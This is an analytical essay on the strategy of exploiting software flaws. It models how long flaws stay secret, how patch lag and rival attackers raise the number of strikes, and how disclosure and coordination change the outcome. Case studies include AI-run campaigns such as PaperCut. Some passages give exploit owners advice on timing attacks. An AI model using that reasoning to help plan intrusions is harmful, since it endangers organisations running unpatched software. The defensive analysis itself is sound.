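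These misses support the view that a flaw can stay secret even while many people are searching. Nor were the flaws running out, since GPT-6 Sol found 43 new ones in the last third of its search, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. But all the searches together cost $53,500 in model fees, or about $370 for each unknown flaw. A great many people can afford to search at that price, and at least one of them may find a flaw that any single searcher would probably miss.

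The Windows test also gives a rough estimate of Persistence. If the older version contained about 200 of the flaws the models found, and 146 were left nine months later, about 27% had disappeared, which is equivalent to a yearly Persistence of about 0.66. The estimate would be higher if the 200 include duplicates. It also covers only flaws that AI can find, which other people may find more easily than most flaws.

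Flaws may not disappear independently of each other. *X.js* (2026), a study of software packages for Node.js, a system for running web programs, finds that almost half of the security advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that had already been fixed in the same package. The share was at most 10% in every year up to 2024. In AI tools, the typical gap between one such advisory and the next was 11 days. One explanation is that people search a package for similar flaws after one is published, though careless AI-written code may also be producing more of them. If the first explanation is right, an attacker's Persistence can drop suddenly when somebody else reports a similar flaw.

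### What the estimates mean for the threshold

In Axelrod and Iliev's die example, with Stealth set to half of Persistence, the best threshold for striking falls from 4 at a Persistence of 1 to 3 at 0.9 or 0.8, and to 2 from 0.7 down to 0.5. At 0.5, striking every year is almost as good as using a threshold of 2, and below 0.5 it is best. The value of the capability falls from 7.69 to 4.52 as Persistence drops from 1 to 0.5.

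The table below applies their formula to the estimates.

| Evidence | Yearly Persistence | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox, with rediscovery spread over three years | 0.98–0.99 | 4 |
| RAND's private stock, rediscovery only | 0.94 | 3 |
| RAND's private stock, average life of an exploit | 0.87 | 3 |
| *Taking Stock* | 0.80–0.85 | 3 |
| Chrome and Firefox, if flaws stayed open for two months | 0.78 | 2 |
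| OpenBSD | 0.77 or more | 2 or more |
| Windows flaws found by AI in Kim and colleagues' test | about 0.66 | 2 |

The older estimates lead to similar advice. Whether a flaw has a 6% or a 20% chance of being rediscovered within a year, its owner should wait for a 3. Duplicates like those the kernel developers describe would change the advice much more. If half of all flaws were found again within a week, and makers repaired them within a few months, hardly any would last a year, and their owners should use them at the first opportunity.

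A more realistic assumption is that AI tools quickly expose some flaws and miss others. Suppose that an owner can't tell which kind a flaw is, that the flaws AI tools can find are all gone within a year, and that the rest keep the Persistence of 0.94 from RAND's study. If AI tools expose a quarter of secret flaws, the owner should still wait for a 3 in the first year. If they expose half, a 2 is high enough, and if they expose three quarters, the owner should strike on any roll. A flaw that is still secret after the first year must be one that AI tools miss, so its owner should wait for a 3. Better search tools could therefore make attackers use new flaws sooner, but not flaws that have already lasted a year.

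The most useful evidence would come from repeating RAND's comparison with a private stock of flaws from 2026. A government agency or exploit broker that already holds such a stock could check each month how many of its flaws had become public or stopped working, though few holders would want to publish the result. The study would need to include flaws found with and without AI, in open and closed software, and to count the flaws the holder had lost as well as those it still had.

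Software makers could more easily publish the dates of every report they receive, including duplicates, and of every repair. Researchers could then divide the number of second reports by the time the flaws went unrepaired, which would avoid the mistake in the three-year browser estimate. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate now because, as *MobileCybench* (2026) notes, they cannot see the private reports a maintainer has already received. Even complete records would leave out people who find a flaw and don't report it, but those people don't close the window until they attack.

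## Whether the first detected attack closes the window for everyone

An attack doesn't close the window at once, although it was assumed to in some of the races described earlier. Owners may take weeks to notice the attack and finish repairs, and every attacker can keep striking until then.

### A model of notice and delay

A small model illustrates how much the delay matters. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that n attackers share a flaw and each strikes r times a week. Defenders notice any given strike with probability q, and the window closes for everybody D weeks after they first notice one, so D is the patch lag. On average, the attackers make 1/q strikes up to and including the first that defenders notice, and another nrD during the patch lag. The expected number of strikes is

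1/q + nrD

and the window stays open for 1/(nrq) + D weeks on average. The table uses one strike per attacker per week and a 5% chance that defenders notice each strike.

| Attackers | Weeks until first notice | Strikes if D = 0 | Strikes if D = 1 | Strikes if D = 6 | Weeks open if D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 22 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
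| 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 8 |

If owners could repair everything immediately, ten attackers would make the same 20 strikes as one, but in 2 weeks instead of 20. With a patch lag of six weeks, one attacker makes 26 strikes in 26 weeks, and ten make 80 in 8 weeks. Rivalry shortens the window in both cases, but it increases the total number of strikes only if there is a patch lag.

The number of victims may grow more slowly than the number of strikes, because rivals may hit the same machines, much as phishers compete for the same money. If 100 servers are exposed and attackers choose targets at random, 26 strikes hit about 23 different servers and 80 strikes hit about 55. The ten attackers make three times as many strikes as the lone attacker but hit only 2.4 times as many victims.

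A careless attacker can protect targets from a careful one. Suppose defenders notice 1% of one attacker's strikes and 20% of another's. The careful attacker alone would make about 106 strikes before the window closed. If both attack, defenders notice a strike within five weeks on average, and the two attackers make only about 22 strikes in total. The careful attacker loses most of what it could have taken, so it has good reason to fear such a rival even when the patch lag is long.

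The model also assumes that only an attack can alert defenders. If honest researchers also find and report the flaw, at a rate of 0.05 per week, rivalry increases the total number of strikes even without a patch lag. A lone attacker makes 10 strikes on average before somebody reports the flaw, and ten attackers make about 18 between them, because together they strike more often in the time it takes a researcher to find it.

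Defenders may also notice a strike long after it happens. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, and for 122 days in espionage cases. In the model, a fixed delay before detection has the same effect as a longer patch lag. If each attacker strikes once a week, a 122-day delay adds about 17 strikes for one attacker and 174 for ten.

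### Exchange in 2021

In December 2020 researchers at DevCore, a Taiwanese security firm, found a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, which organisations use to run their own email servers. They named it ProxyLogon and reported it to Microsoft on 5 January 2021, together with a second flaw that made it more dangerous. One of the researchers publicly hoped that there was "no bug collision or duplicate", but somebody else had already found ProxyLogon. Unit 42 (2021), the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, dates the first known attack to 3 January.

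The Danish firm Dubex reportedly told Microsoft about the attacks on 27 January, and the American firm Volexity did so on 2 February. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, 58 days after the first known attack and 34 days after Dubex's report. If telling Microsoft had been enough to close the window, it would have lasted a few weeks at most.

The number of attackers rose sharply just before the patch. A news article republished by Packet Storm lists six groups that used the flaws before the patch was released. Hafnium, which Microsoft describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had started by early January. The other five first appeared between 28 February and 2 March, the last of them a few hours before Microsoft released the patch. The security firm FireEye had also seen three clusters of attacks since January, each apparently the work of one attacker. These clusters may belong to the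 same groups.

Five groups probably did not find the same flaws independently and start using them within three days. Costin Raiu of the security firm Kaspersky suggested, among other possibilities, that the exploit had been for sale and that its price fell because a patch might be coming. If so, the approaching end of the window brought in new attackers, whereas the number of attackers in the model is fixed.

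The patch attracted still more attackers. *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021), by the security firm ESET, describes many more groups scanning for Exchange servers and breaking into them in bulk from the following day. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long period.) ESET found traces of attacks on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. On 8 March, six days after the patch, Unit 42 estimated that more than 125,000 servers were still unpatched.

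The model can reflect this if we divide the patch lag into two parts. Let A be the time from the first notice to the patch, when only the n original attackers can strike, and let B be the time from the patch to the repair, when m attackers can. The expected number of strikes is then

1/q + nrA + mrB

Suppose one group strikes once a week before the patch is released, and ten groups each strike once a week afterwards. The lone group makes about five strikes in the 34 days between Dubex's report and the patch. The ten groups make that many in three and a half days, so a day's delay in installing the patch does ten times as much harm as a day's delay in releasing it.

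In reality, the groups targeted very different numbers of servers. One cluster targeted about 650 within hours of the patch, while ESET linked several of the others to only one or two each. The total rate of attack, nr, therefore mattered much more than the number of groups, because a single attacker working in bulk can do more damage than nine who choose their targets carefully.

The Exchange attacks support the claim that rivals add attacks while owners are slow to repair their systems. We can't tell how many victims the rivals added, because nobody knows how many servers Hafnium would have taken on its own. ESET found organisations that several groups had targeted, and a gang that mined cryptocurrency on hacked servers used some that others had probably broken into first. The number of organisations attacked also rose less than the number of attacks.

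### SharePoint and other flaws of 2025

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that at least two clusters of attackers used the flaw before Microsoft's patches in late July and that three more did so afterwards. Mandiant counts only the attackers it finds in its investigations, so the true numbers are probably higher. As with Exchange, new attackers joined in after the patch was released.

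If two attackers each strike once a week before a patch, and five each do so for the six weeks after it, the five make 30 strikes in that time, compared with the 12 the original two would have made. The newcomers don't need to find the flaw themselves, because they can study the patch. A flaw in software from the German company SAP followed this pattern. Several clusters of attackers exploited it before the patch in April, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups did so afterwards.

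In September 2025, attackers who claimed to belong to Clop sent extortion emails to victims of a flaw in Oracle's business software. Help Net Security reports evidence of successful attacks from August. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, but they can finish stealing first. An attacker who does this loses nothing when the emails alert the software's maker, although organizations that run the software still have to hurry to keep other attackers out.

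### How quickly owners install patches

Owners repair their machines on different days, whereas the model assumes they all do so on the same day. But if they repair a constant share of the remaining machines each week, the formula still gives the expected number of strikes on unrepaired machines, with B as the average time to repair.

The American telecoms company Verizon found in its yearly report on data breaches that the median time for organisations to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says the report covers November 2024 to October 2025, so its data predate the AI systems that found so many flaws in 2026.

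A median understates B because some owners take far longer than others. If owners repair a constant share of the remaining machines each week, a median of 43 days implies an average of 62 days, or nearly nine weeks, and a median of 32 days implies about six and a half weeks. The longer median adds about 2.3 strikes if one attacker strikes once a week, and 23 if ten do. The true average may be higher still. If organisations had fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws, the 43 days probably covers only those.

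### PaperCut in 2026

PaperCut, which makes software that schools and companies use to manage printing, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* (2026), by the security firm GreyNoise, describes what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. GreyNoise was already watching a server that the attacker used.

The attacker started on 31 August with the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. AI agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the work. They broke into their first real victim in just under four hours. The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, it had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

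This attacker alone was enough to make slow patching dangerous. The campaign ended six days after the advisory, so an organisation that took a week to install the patch was too late, and one that took Verizon's median of 43 days was several weeks too late. Warning owners about the first few attacks would not have helped much either, because the attacker hit hundreds of targets before most owners could have responded.

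The attacker gained less than the number of victims suggests. GreyNoise saw it obtain domain-administrator access, which gives control of an organisation's whole network, at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or about 3%. As in Allodi's two-stage model, getting in was much easier than reaching anything valuable. Where the attacker did gain full control, it needed between 5 and 144 minutes. However, it did not follow up on every break-in straight away, so some of the other organisations may have escaped only because it had not yet tried.

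Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* rightly warns against concluding that attackers will exploit every new flaw within four hours. GreyNoise followed an attacker who succeeded, and we don't know how many others started with the same advisory and failed.

### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers repaired two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server. Wiz and others had found these flaws with the help of AI, as described earlier. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026) dates the first report to 11 August, ten weeks before the patch. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) adds that the maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent.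 Knowing about a flaw therefore leads to a repair only if somebody understands the danger.

At least one attacker knew of the flaws before they were patched. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reported that one of the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days before their disclosure. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it does not know how the attacker learned of them. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) says these appeared to come from several attackers, though Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system.

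Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. Not all were hostile. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) examined about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws and found that about a third carried labels presenting them as defensive, for example as checks for unpatched servers. An attacker could use the same label, but many organisations were testing their own servers.

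Nearly a week after disclosure, most services whose version was visible still appeared vulnerable. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Censys, a firm that surveys the internet, counted about 11.2 million services running a repaired version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one. Over 60 million more did not reveal their version. Some of the 32.5 million may have been safe, since suppliers often repair old versions without changing the version number. Patching surged for two days and then fell sharply.

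IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains much of the delay. About 24 million services ran PHP versions that no longer get official releases. Among services with a repaired version available, about 11 million had installed it and 8.8 million had not. More than half of the owners who could easily update had done so within a week, much faster than Verizon's median of 43 days. These flaws were widely publicized, and some governments took their sites offline until they could install the patch.

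There was no sign of a disaster in the first week, although the model predicts one with so many attackers and open servers. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no publicly known successful attacks as of the afternoon of 26 October. Unit 42 had withdrawn a claim that a European government agency was a victim. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) then described the first confirmed victims. The security firm Dream had found that Chinese attackers broke into 25 servers in a campaign that started on 23 October, two days after the patch.

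Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) gives a reason for the small number. An exploit that works on one server rarely works on the next without changes, so most attempts fail. If each strike succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes is

s × (1/q + nrA + mrB)

Millions of attempts do little damage if s is tiny, but s can rise while servers remain unpatched. SC Media reports that the head of the security firm Trail of Bits described his company's unpublished exploit as reliable enough for ordinary servers. If attackers develop something similar, owners who still haven't patched will be in much greater danger than they were in October.

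The victim count may also rise. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, saying that compromises usually come to light weeks or months later. Early evidence is a better guide to how many attackers tried than to how many succeeded.

### What time-to-exploit figures measure

The time to exploit is the interval between the release of a patch and the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Kutscher estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days and infers that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. Help Net Security reports earlier figures of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

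These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited. If attackers exploit 20 out of 1,000 new flaws, the average leaves out the other 980. A mean of minus seven days therefore does not imply that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch. The average could even fall because attackers stopped exploiting old flaws, which would be good news for owners.

A mean can also mislead about the flaws it does cover. Suppose that attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 200 days before its patch. The mean is minus 11 days, although patching within a week would have been soon enough for nine of the ten flaws. Better detection also lowers the mean without any change in attackers' behaviour, because investigators trace attacks back to earlier dates, as Cisco's did when they found activity from 2023.

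The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, makes more dramatic claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026), the site's average exploit time fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, and the site predicts an hour in 2027 and eventually a minute. It also says that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before disclosure rose from 31% to 73%. The site acknowledges that it tracks only disclosed flaws with publicly visible exploits, and that secret exploits may be older.

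Attackers will seem faster in recent years of such data even if their speed hasn't changed. An attack that comes a year after disclosure can appear in the data for flaws disclosed in 2021, but not yet in the data for 2026. Suppose attackers take between 0 and 52 weeks to exploit a flaw, with every delay equally likely, so the true average is 26 weeks. If flaws are disclosed at a steady rate, those from the past 12 weeks will show an average delay of only 4 weeks, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet.

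This casts particular doubt on the Clock's finding that no flaw from 2026 remained unused after six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from 2025. The data include only flaws with a known exploit, so the chart leaves out flaws that attackers will never use and those they haven't used yet. A fair comparison would follow all the flaws disclosed in each year for the same length of time and count how many attackers used within, say, six weeks.

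The Clock and Google also seem to treat early attacks differently. A series that counts an attack 30 days before the patch as minus 30 can easily fall below zero, as Google's has, so predicting that such a series would settle at one minute would make no sense. The two figures probably don't belong on the same graph, though both suggest that attackers have become faster.

Neither figure measures how long the window stays open. Time to exploit measures when the first known attacker starts, while the number of victims depends on how many others join in and when owners finish patching. If the first attack comes one week after the patch is released instead of four, a company that patches within two days is just as safe, but one that patches after six weeks is exposed for five weeks instead of two.

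### Faster patching

Faster patching reduces B, and each week saved prevents mr strikes, which is ten times as many with ten attackers as with one. Faster patching also weakens the link between rivalry and harm, because extra rivals add few strikes if owners can repair their machines within days.

But patching modestly faster may achieve little if most of the attacks come early. Suppose the number of strikes halves each week after a patch is released. Owners who install it in three weeks instead of six avoid only 11% of the strikes they would otherwise have faced after its release, while those who install it in one week avoid 49%. Even patching in one week would not have protected PaperCut's customers from the attacker that GreyNoise watched.

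Automatic updates can install a patch before mass attacks begin. In 2026, WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, released a patch for a serious set of flaws and forced sites to install it where it could. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* reports that the first probe came the next morning and mass attacks began about 16 hours later. Monthly maintenance was too slow to prevent these attacks, but sites that updated themselves within hours were protected before they began.

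Attackers may respond by striking faster. If owners halve B and attackers double r, the number of strikes after the patch stays the same. But attackers can't speed up without limit, and an attacker who rushes has less time to test an exploit, so s may fall.

### Silent fixes

A maker can also release a patch without saying that it repairs a dangerous flaw. If nobody works out what changed, the number of attackers stays at n instead of rising to m. But owners then don't know that the update is urgent, so B gets longer.

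Suppose one attacker is exploiting a flaw before it is publicly announced and ten do so afterwards, each striking once a week. Owners take six weeks to install an announced patch and twelve to install a silent one. The announced patch allows 60 strikes. The silent patch allows only 12 if the flaw stays secret, but about 119 if the other attackers discover it after one day. The maker has to keep the flaw secret for nearly seven weeks for the silent patch to result in fewer strikes than the announced one.

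The first detected attack on popular software now seems unlikely to close the window for everyone. In April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, notified hosting companies of a flaw without giving it a CVE number and released a patch about four hours later. R-fx Networks' *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* (2026) says the firm's researchers compared the new version with the old one and worked out the flaw that same evening. Attackers can do this too. Eurasia Review reports that Google found AI agents in November 2026 that somebody had set up to compare software before and after patches and prepare exploits from the differences, though Google did not show that all of those exploits worked.

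A maker may also reveal a flaw by patching some versions of a product before others. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, found an attacker using a flaw in a Cisco product before Cisco had issued complete patches for every affected version. Customers could protect themselves if their version had a patch, but the rest had to wait while anyone could study the patches already released.

Keeping quiet about why a patch matters does much less harm when software updates itself. Machines then install the patch just as quickly whether or not their owners know the reason for it, so even two days of secrecy protects the machines that update on the first day.

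### Delayed disclosure

Makers can instead keep the flaw and the patch secret until everybody is ready. This lengthens A in the hope of shortening B. Each extra week of secrecy allows nr more strikes, and each week cut from the average repair time prevents mr strikes. With one secret attacker and ten after disclosure, an extra week of secrecy is worthwhile if it shortens the average repair by more than a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. With five secret attackers, it must shorten the average repair by more than half a week. If nobody else has the flaw, the only downside of waiting is the risk of rediscovery or a leak.

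Some owners can repair many other people's machines, so telling them first can be especially useful. According to R-fx Networks' *cPanel SessionScribe field notes week 1* (2026), hosting companies had about 27 hours between the private notice and the publication of a working exploit. A company that protected thousands of customers' servers in that time shut out attackers who arrived after the exploit was published. This did not help servers that earlier attackers had already entered, and R-fx Networks found signs of attacks from before the notice.

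A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. PHP's developers brought their release forward by a day after the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on 20 October. According to Fastly's timeline, a company that had helped to find the flaws then published a video of its exploit by mistake, and another firm released software containing the fix more than six hours early. Such a leak is the worst case in the model, because the number of attackers rises from n to m before owners have a patch to install.

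None of those leaks explains the attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October. Nobody has proved why five groups suddenly began attacking Exchange before the patch either, although Unit 42 noted that one of the passwords attackers used on 28 February was "orange", perhaps after the DevCore researcher known as Orange Tsai. Makers who delay disclosure assume that n is small, and they can easily be wrong. Microsoft had planned to release the Exchange patch on 9 March but released it on 2 March, which spared owners another week in which at least six groups could attack and nobody could install a patch.

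## Whether attackers can coordinate

At least six groups were attacking Exchange servers before Microsoft released its patch, but nobody has shown that they agreed on a date. Whether such an agreement would make things worse for the targets depends on why the attackers need one another.

Sometimes each attacker can succeed alone, but the first strike may warn the target and ruin everyone else's chances. We can call this the spoiling problem. The attackers would gain as a group if they all held back until a good moment or all struck at once. In the turnout problem, an attack works only if enough attackers join. Speculators trying to break a fixed exchange rate and protesters trying to overload a website both face this problem. In December 2010 the activist network Anonymous called off an attack on Amazon's website because too few people were taking part.

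Distrust among attackers makes them strike sooner if they can spoil one another's chances, but it may stop them from striking at all if they need others to attack with them.

### Attacks that need enough participants

Morris and Shin (1998) point out in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* that Europe's system of linked exchange rates was vulnerable for at least two years before speculators broke it in the early 1990s, and that the Mexican peso was vulnerable for perhaps a year before its crisis. At any time in those periods, enough speculators selling together could have forced the governments to give up their fixed rates.

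*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) uses a simple model in which many attackers decide at the same time whether to attack. Taking part costs c, a number between 0 and 1, and each participant in a successful attack wins a prize of 1. The attack succeeds if the share of attackers who join is greater than θ, the strength of the target. If θ is below 0, the target falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

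When θ is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on what the attackers expect one another to do. If they all know θ exactly, there are two equilibria. Either everybody attacks and each gains 1 − c, or nobody attacks, because a lone attacker would lose c. The theory can't predict which will happen.

Morris and Shin showed that this ambiguity disappears if each attacker has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. Suppose that attackers join if their estimates are below some cutoff, and consider one whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. This attacker has no idea whether the others' estimates are higher or lower, so the share who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it exceeds θ is 1 − θ. An attacker at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so this chance has to equal the cost, c. The target therefore falls only if θ is below

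θ* = 1 − c

If c is 0.3, targets with strength below 0.7 fall. Those with strength between 0.7 and 1 survive only because the attackers cannot coordinate. If all the attackers attacked one of these targets, each would gain 0.7.

Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most 0.05, with every error in that range equally likely. The cutoff is then 0.72. If the target's strength is 0.68, 90% of attackers have estimates below the cutoff and attack, so the target falls. If its strength is 0.75, only 20% attack, and they fail and lose 0.3 each. If its strength is 0.80, nobody attacks. Yet no attacker's estimate is above 0.85, so they all know that the true strength is at most 0.90 and that a united attack would succeed.

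Raising the cost of an attack protects more targets. If c rises from 0.3 to 0.5, targets with strengths between 0.5 and 0.7 become safe. The increase would not deter attackers who could coordinate, since a united attack would still be profitable against any target weaker than 1. Morris and Shin's model therefore gives some support to economists who want to discourage speculation by making currency trades more expensive. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) finds the same threshold in a game where attackers can see a policy variable, r, before they decide, with r in place of c.

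A few committed attackers can encourage the rest. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) includes partisans, who attack however strong they think the target is. If partisans are a share α of attackers, the threshold in the simple model becomes 1 − (1 − α)c. If c is 0.3 and a fifth of attackers are partisans, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.76.

The unique threshold also requires attackers to rely mainly on private information. If they all trust the same accurate public report, each knows what the others know, and both outcomes become possible again. Morris and Shin conclude that how public the information is matters more than how much of it there is. A target may therefore be safer when many attackers separately suspect that it is weak than when a newspaper confirms it. *Speculative attacks* finds that the unique threshold remains even if attackers can see "sunspots", public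 events unrelated to the target's strength.

The currency crises are consistent with this theory but don't prove it. Nobody can measure θ directly, so we can't tell whether the European currencies had become weaker than the threshold or the speculators had changed their expectations. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) adapts the model to coups, where researchers can at least compare many countries and years.

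### When nobody knows who will move next

Morris and Shin's attackers decide only once, but real speculators can wait. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) study professional traders who realise that a share price is too high. Less careful investors keep pushing the price up, and it crashes once a certain fraction of the professionals have sold. Each professional wants to profit from the rise and sell just before the crash, but they notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many noticed earlier.

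Suppose the professionals notice the overpricing at different times over a period of 60 weeks, the crash comes when half of them have sold, and the price rises 1% a week faster than the true value of the shares. If they all wait equally long after noticing, the crash comes 30 weeks after the first sale. A trader who is about to sell knows only that the first sale happened sometime in the past 30 weeks, so the chance of a crash in the coming week is about 1 in 30.

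Holding the shares for another week earns an extra 1% but risks losing the excess of the price over the true value. The gain equals the expected loss when this excess reaches 30% of the price, about 36 weeks after the overpricing starts. Each trader therefore sells about six weeks after noticing the overpricing. This is the rule for a lone attacker, g′/g = λ, adjusted because a crash destroys only part of the gain.

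The table applies the same reasoning to other periods. It assumes that the traders have no other information about when the overpricing began.

| Period over which traders notice | Wait after noticing | Time from start of overpricing to crash | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | None | None |
| 20 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 10% |
| 60 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 35.7 weeks | 30% |
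| 100 weeks | 19.3 weeks | 69.3 weeks | 50% |

The first row is an example of preemption. If all the traders notice the bubble at the same moment, each tries to sell just before the others, and it bursts immediately. In his lecture slides, Brunnermeier describes this as the competitive element dominating. The two criminal groups who knew about each other struck in week 0 for the same reason. Traders can wait when they are uncertain about the order in which they noticed the bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that this lack of synchronisation benefits traders by letting them profit from the bubble for longer.

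Guessing wrong can be expensive. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros, kept internet shares in 2000 although he knew they were overvalued. He resigned that April after heavy losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

News can also cause a crash far larger than its content justifies, because it gives the traders a signal to sell at the same time. The release of a patch similarly gives many hackers a reason to attack on the same day. But a hacker with a working exploit doesn't need the others to join in, so uncertainty about what others will do protects the target much less than it protects an overpriced share.

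### Agreeing not to spoil the attack

An agreement could be very valuable to attackers who would otherwise race. The two groups that each find one victim a week end up with nothing if they know about each other. They could instead agree to strike at the same hour in week 10.

If the groups have found different victims, each can expect 3.7, the same as without a rival. Neither gains by striking early, so each only needs to be confident that the other will keep to the date. If they have found the same victims and split them equally, each can expect only 1.8. Either could then get almost 3.7 by striking a day early, so the agreement is likely to fail.

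Two groups might cooperate if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that a group that cheats gets nothing from any flaw the two share later. Cheating is then unprofitable if, after each flaw, there is at least a 50% chance that they will share another. Five groups with the same victims would need a chance of at least 80%, because each would receive a smaller share by cooperating. The groups would also need to know who had cheated, which is difficult when attackers hide their identities.

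### What a sole holder can do

An attacker who is the only one with an exploit can delay using it without needing an agreement with rivals. Clop could test its MOVEit exploit, leave it unused and then attack on a holiday weekend. The security firm Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations, many of which lost data through a supplier. If five groups had held the exploit, any of them could have alerted MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, by using it long before Clop was ready.

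Clop also chose when to reveal its 2025 campaign against Oracle E-Business Suite. The first thefts took place in August, and Clop waited weeks before sending its extortion emails. Oracle released a patch on 4 October. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) lists GoldVein as the malware Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations. SecurityWeek's summary of the report identifies GoldVein as the program Clop used in the Oracle campaign. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims, but the finding suggests that one group with one exploit can account for a large share of a year's serious incidents.

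Clop may not have been the only attacker with the Oracle exploit. On 3 October another group, calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, published an exploit for Oracle's software. If that group had used or published it in August, Clop would probably have had fewer victims. Until a rival acts, an attacker can behave the same way whether or not it is the only one with an exploit.

### Brokers and shared suppliers

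Exploit brokers buy exploits from their developers and sell them to governments and other customers. A broker can prevent a race by selling each exploit to only one customer. Emails stolen from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team in 2015 show that it bought an Adobe Flash exploit for $45,000, and that the seller wanted more than three times as much for an exclusive sale. The firm paid in instalments, which give a seller a reason to keep quiet, because the buyer can stop paying if the flaw becomes public.

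Part of that difference compensates the seller for giving up other sales. In the model of two groups that may be rivals, a buyer would pay three times as much for exclusivity if it thought there was a two-in-three chance that the other group had the exploit.

A buyer has to trust the broker to keep its promise, and a government has to trust the people it employs to write exploits. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing exploit material and selling it to a Russian broker. His employer had meant it only for the American government and selected allies.

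Some state-linked groups probably share suppliers. In 2014 Symantec described several groups whose zero-day attacks relied on the same set of tools, known as Elderwood. It thought the groups either belonged to one organisation or bought from the same source. In 2024 Google found that the Russian group APT29 had used exploits identical or very similar to ones two spyware vendors had used earlier. Google did not know how the group had obtained them.

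An office that supplies the same exploit to several agencies could tell them all to wait. Without such an order, the agencies become rivals even though they share a supplier. Spies also steal from one another. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that the Russian group Turla had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers, almost certainly without that group's knowledge.

### Passing on access in 22 seconds

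The clearest evidence of cooperation comes from criminals who divide up the work. One group breaks into many computers, often with fake software updates or malicious advertisements, and a second group uses that access to demand a ransom. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It also found that 30% of the ransomware cases it investigated in 2025 started from an earlier break-in, and Kutscher gives the 2024 figure as 15%.

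The first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums and wait for a buyer. Mandiant believes that many such groups now work directly with a partner and install the partner's tools during the break-in. In many cases the delivery may be automatic. Mandiant notes that the partner can start whenever it likes, so the 22-second median does not measure how soon a second criminal begins using the access.

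The change still matters to defenders, who used to have several hours to remove what looked like a minor infection. Suppose they removed half of these infections within eight hours, at a constant rate. The criminals would then lose half of their break-ins if the second group got access after eight hours, but only about one in 1,900 if it got access after 22 seconds.

However, a fast hand-off is not evidence that rivals can agree on a date. The two groups in a hand-off do different jobs, and each earns more when the other does well, whereas two ransomware gangs with the same exploit compete for the same victims. To agree on a date, each gang would have to give up profits it could take immediately.

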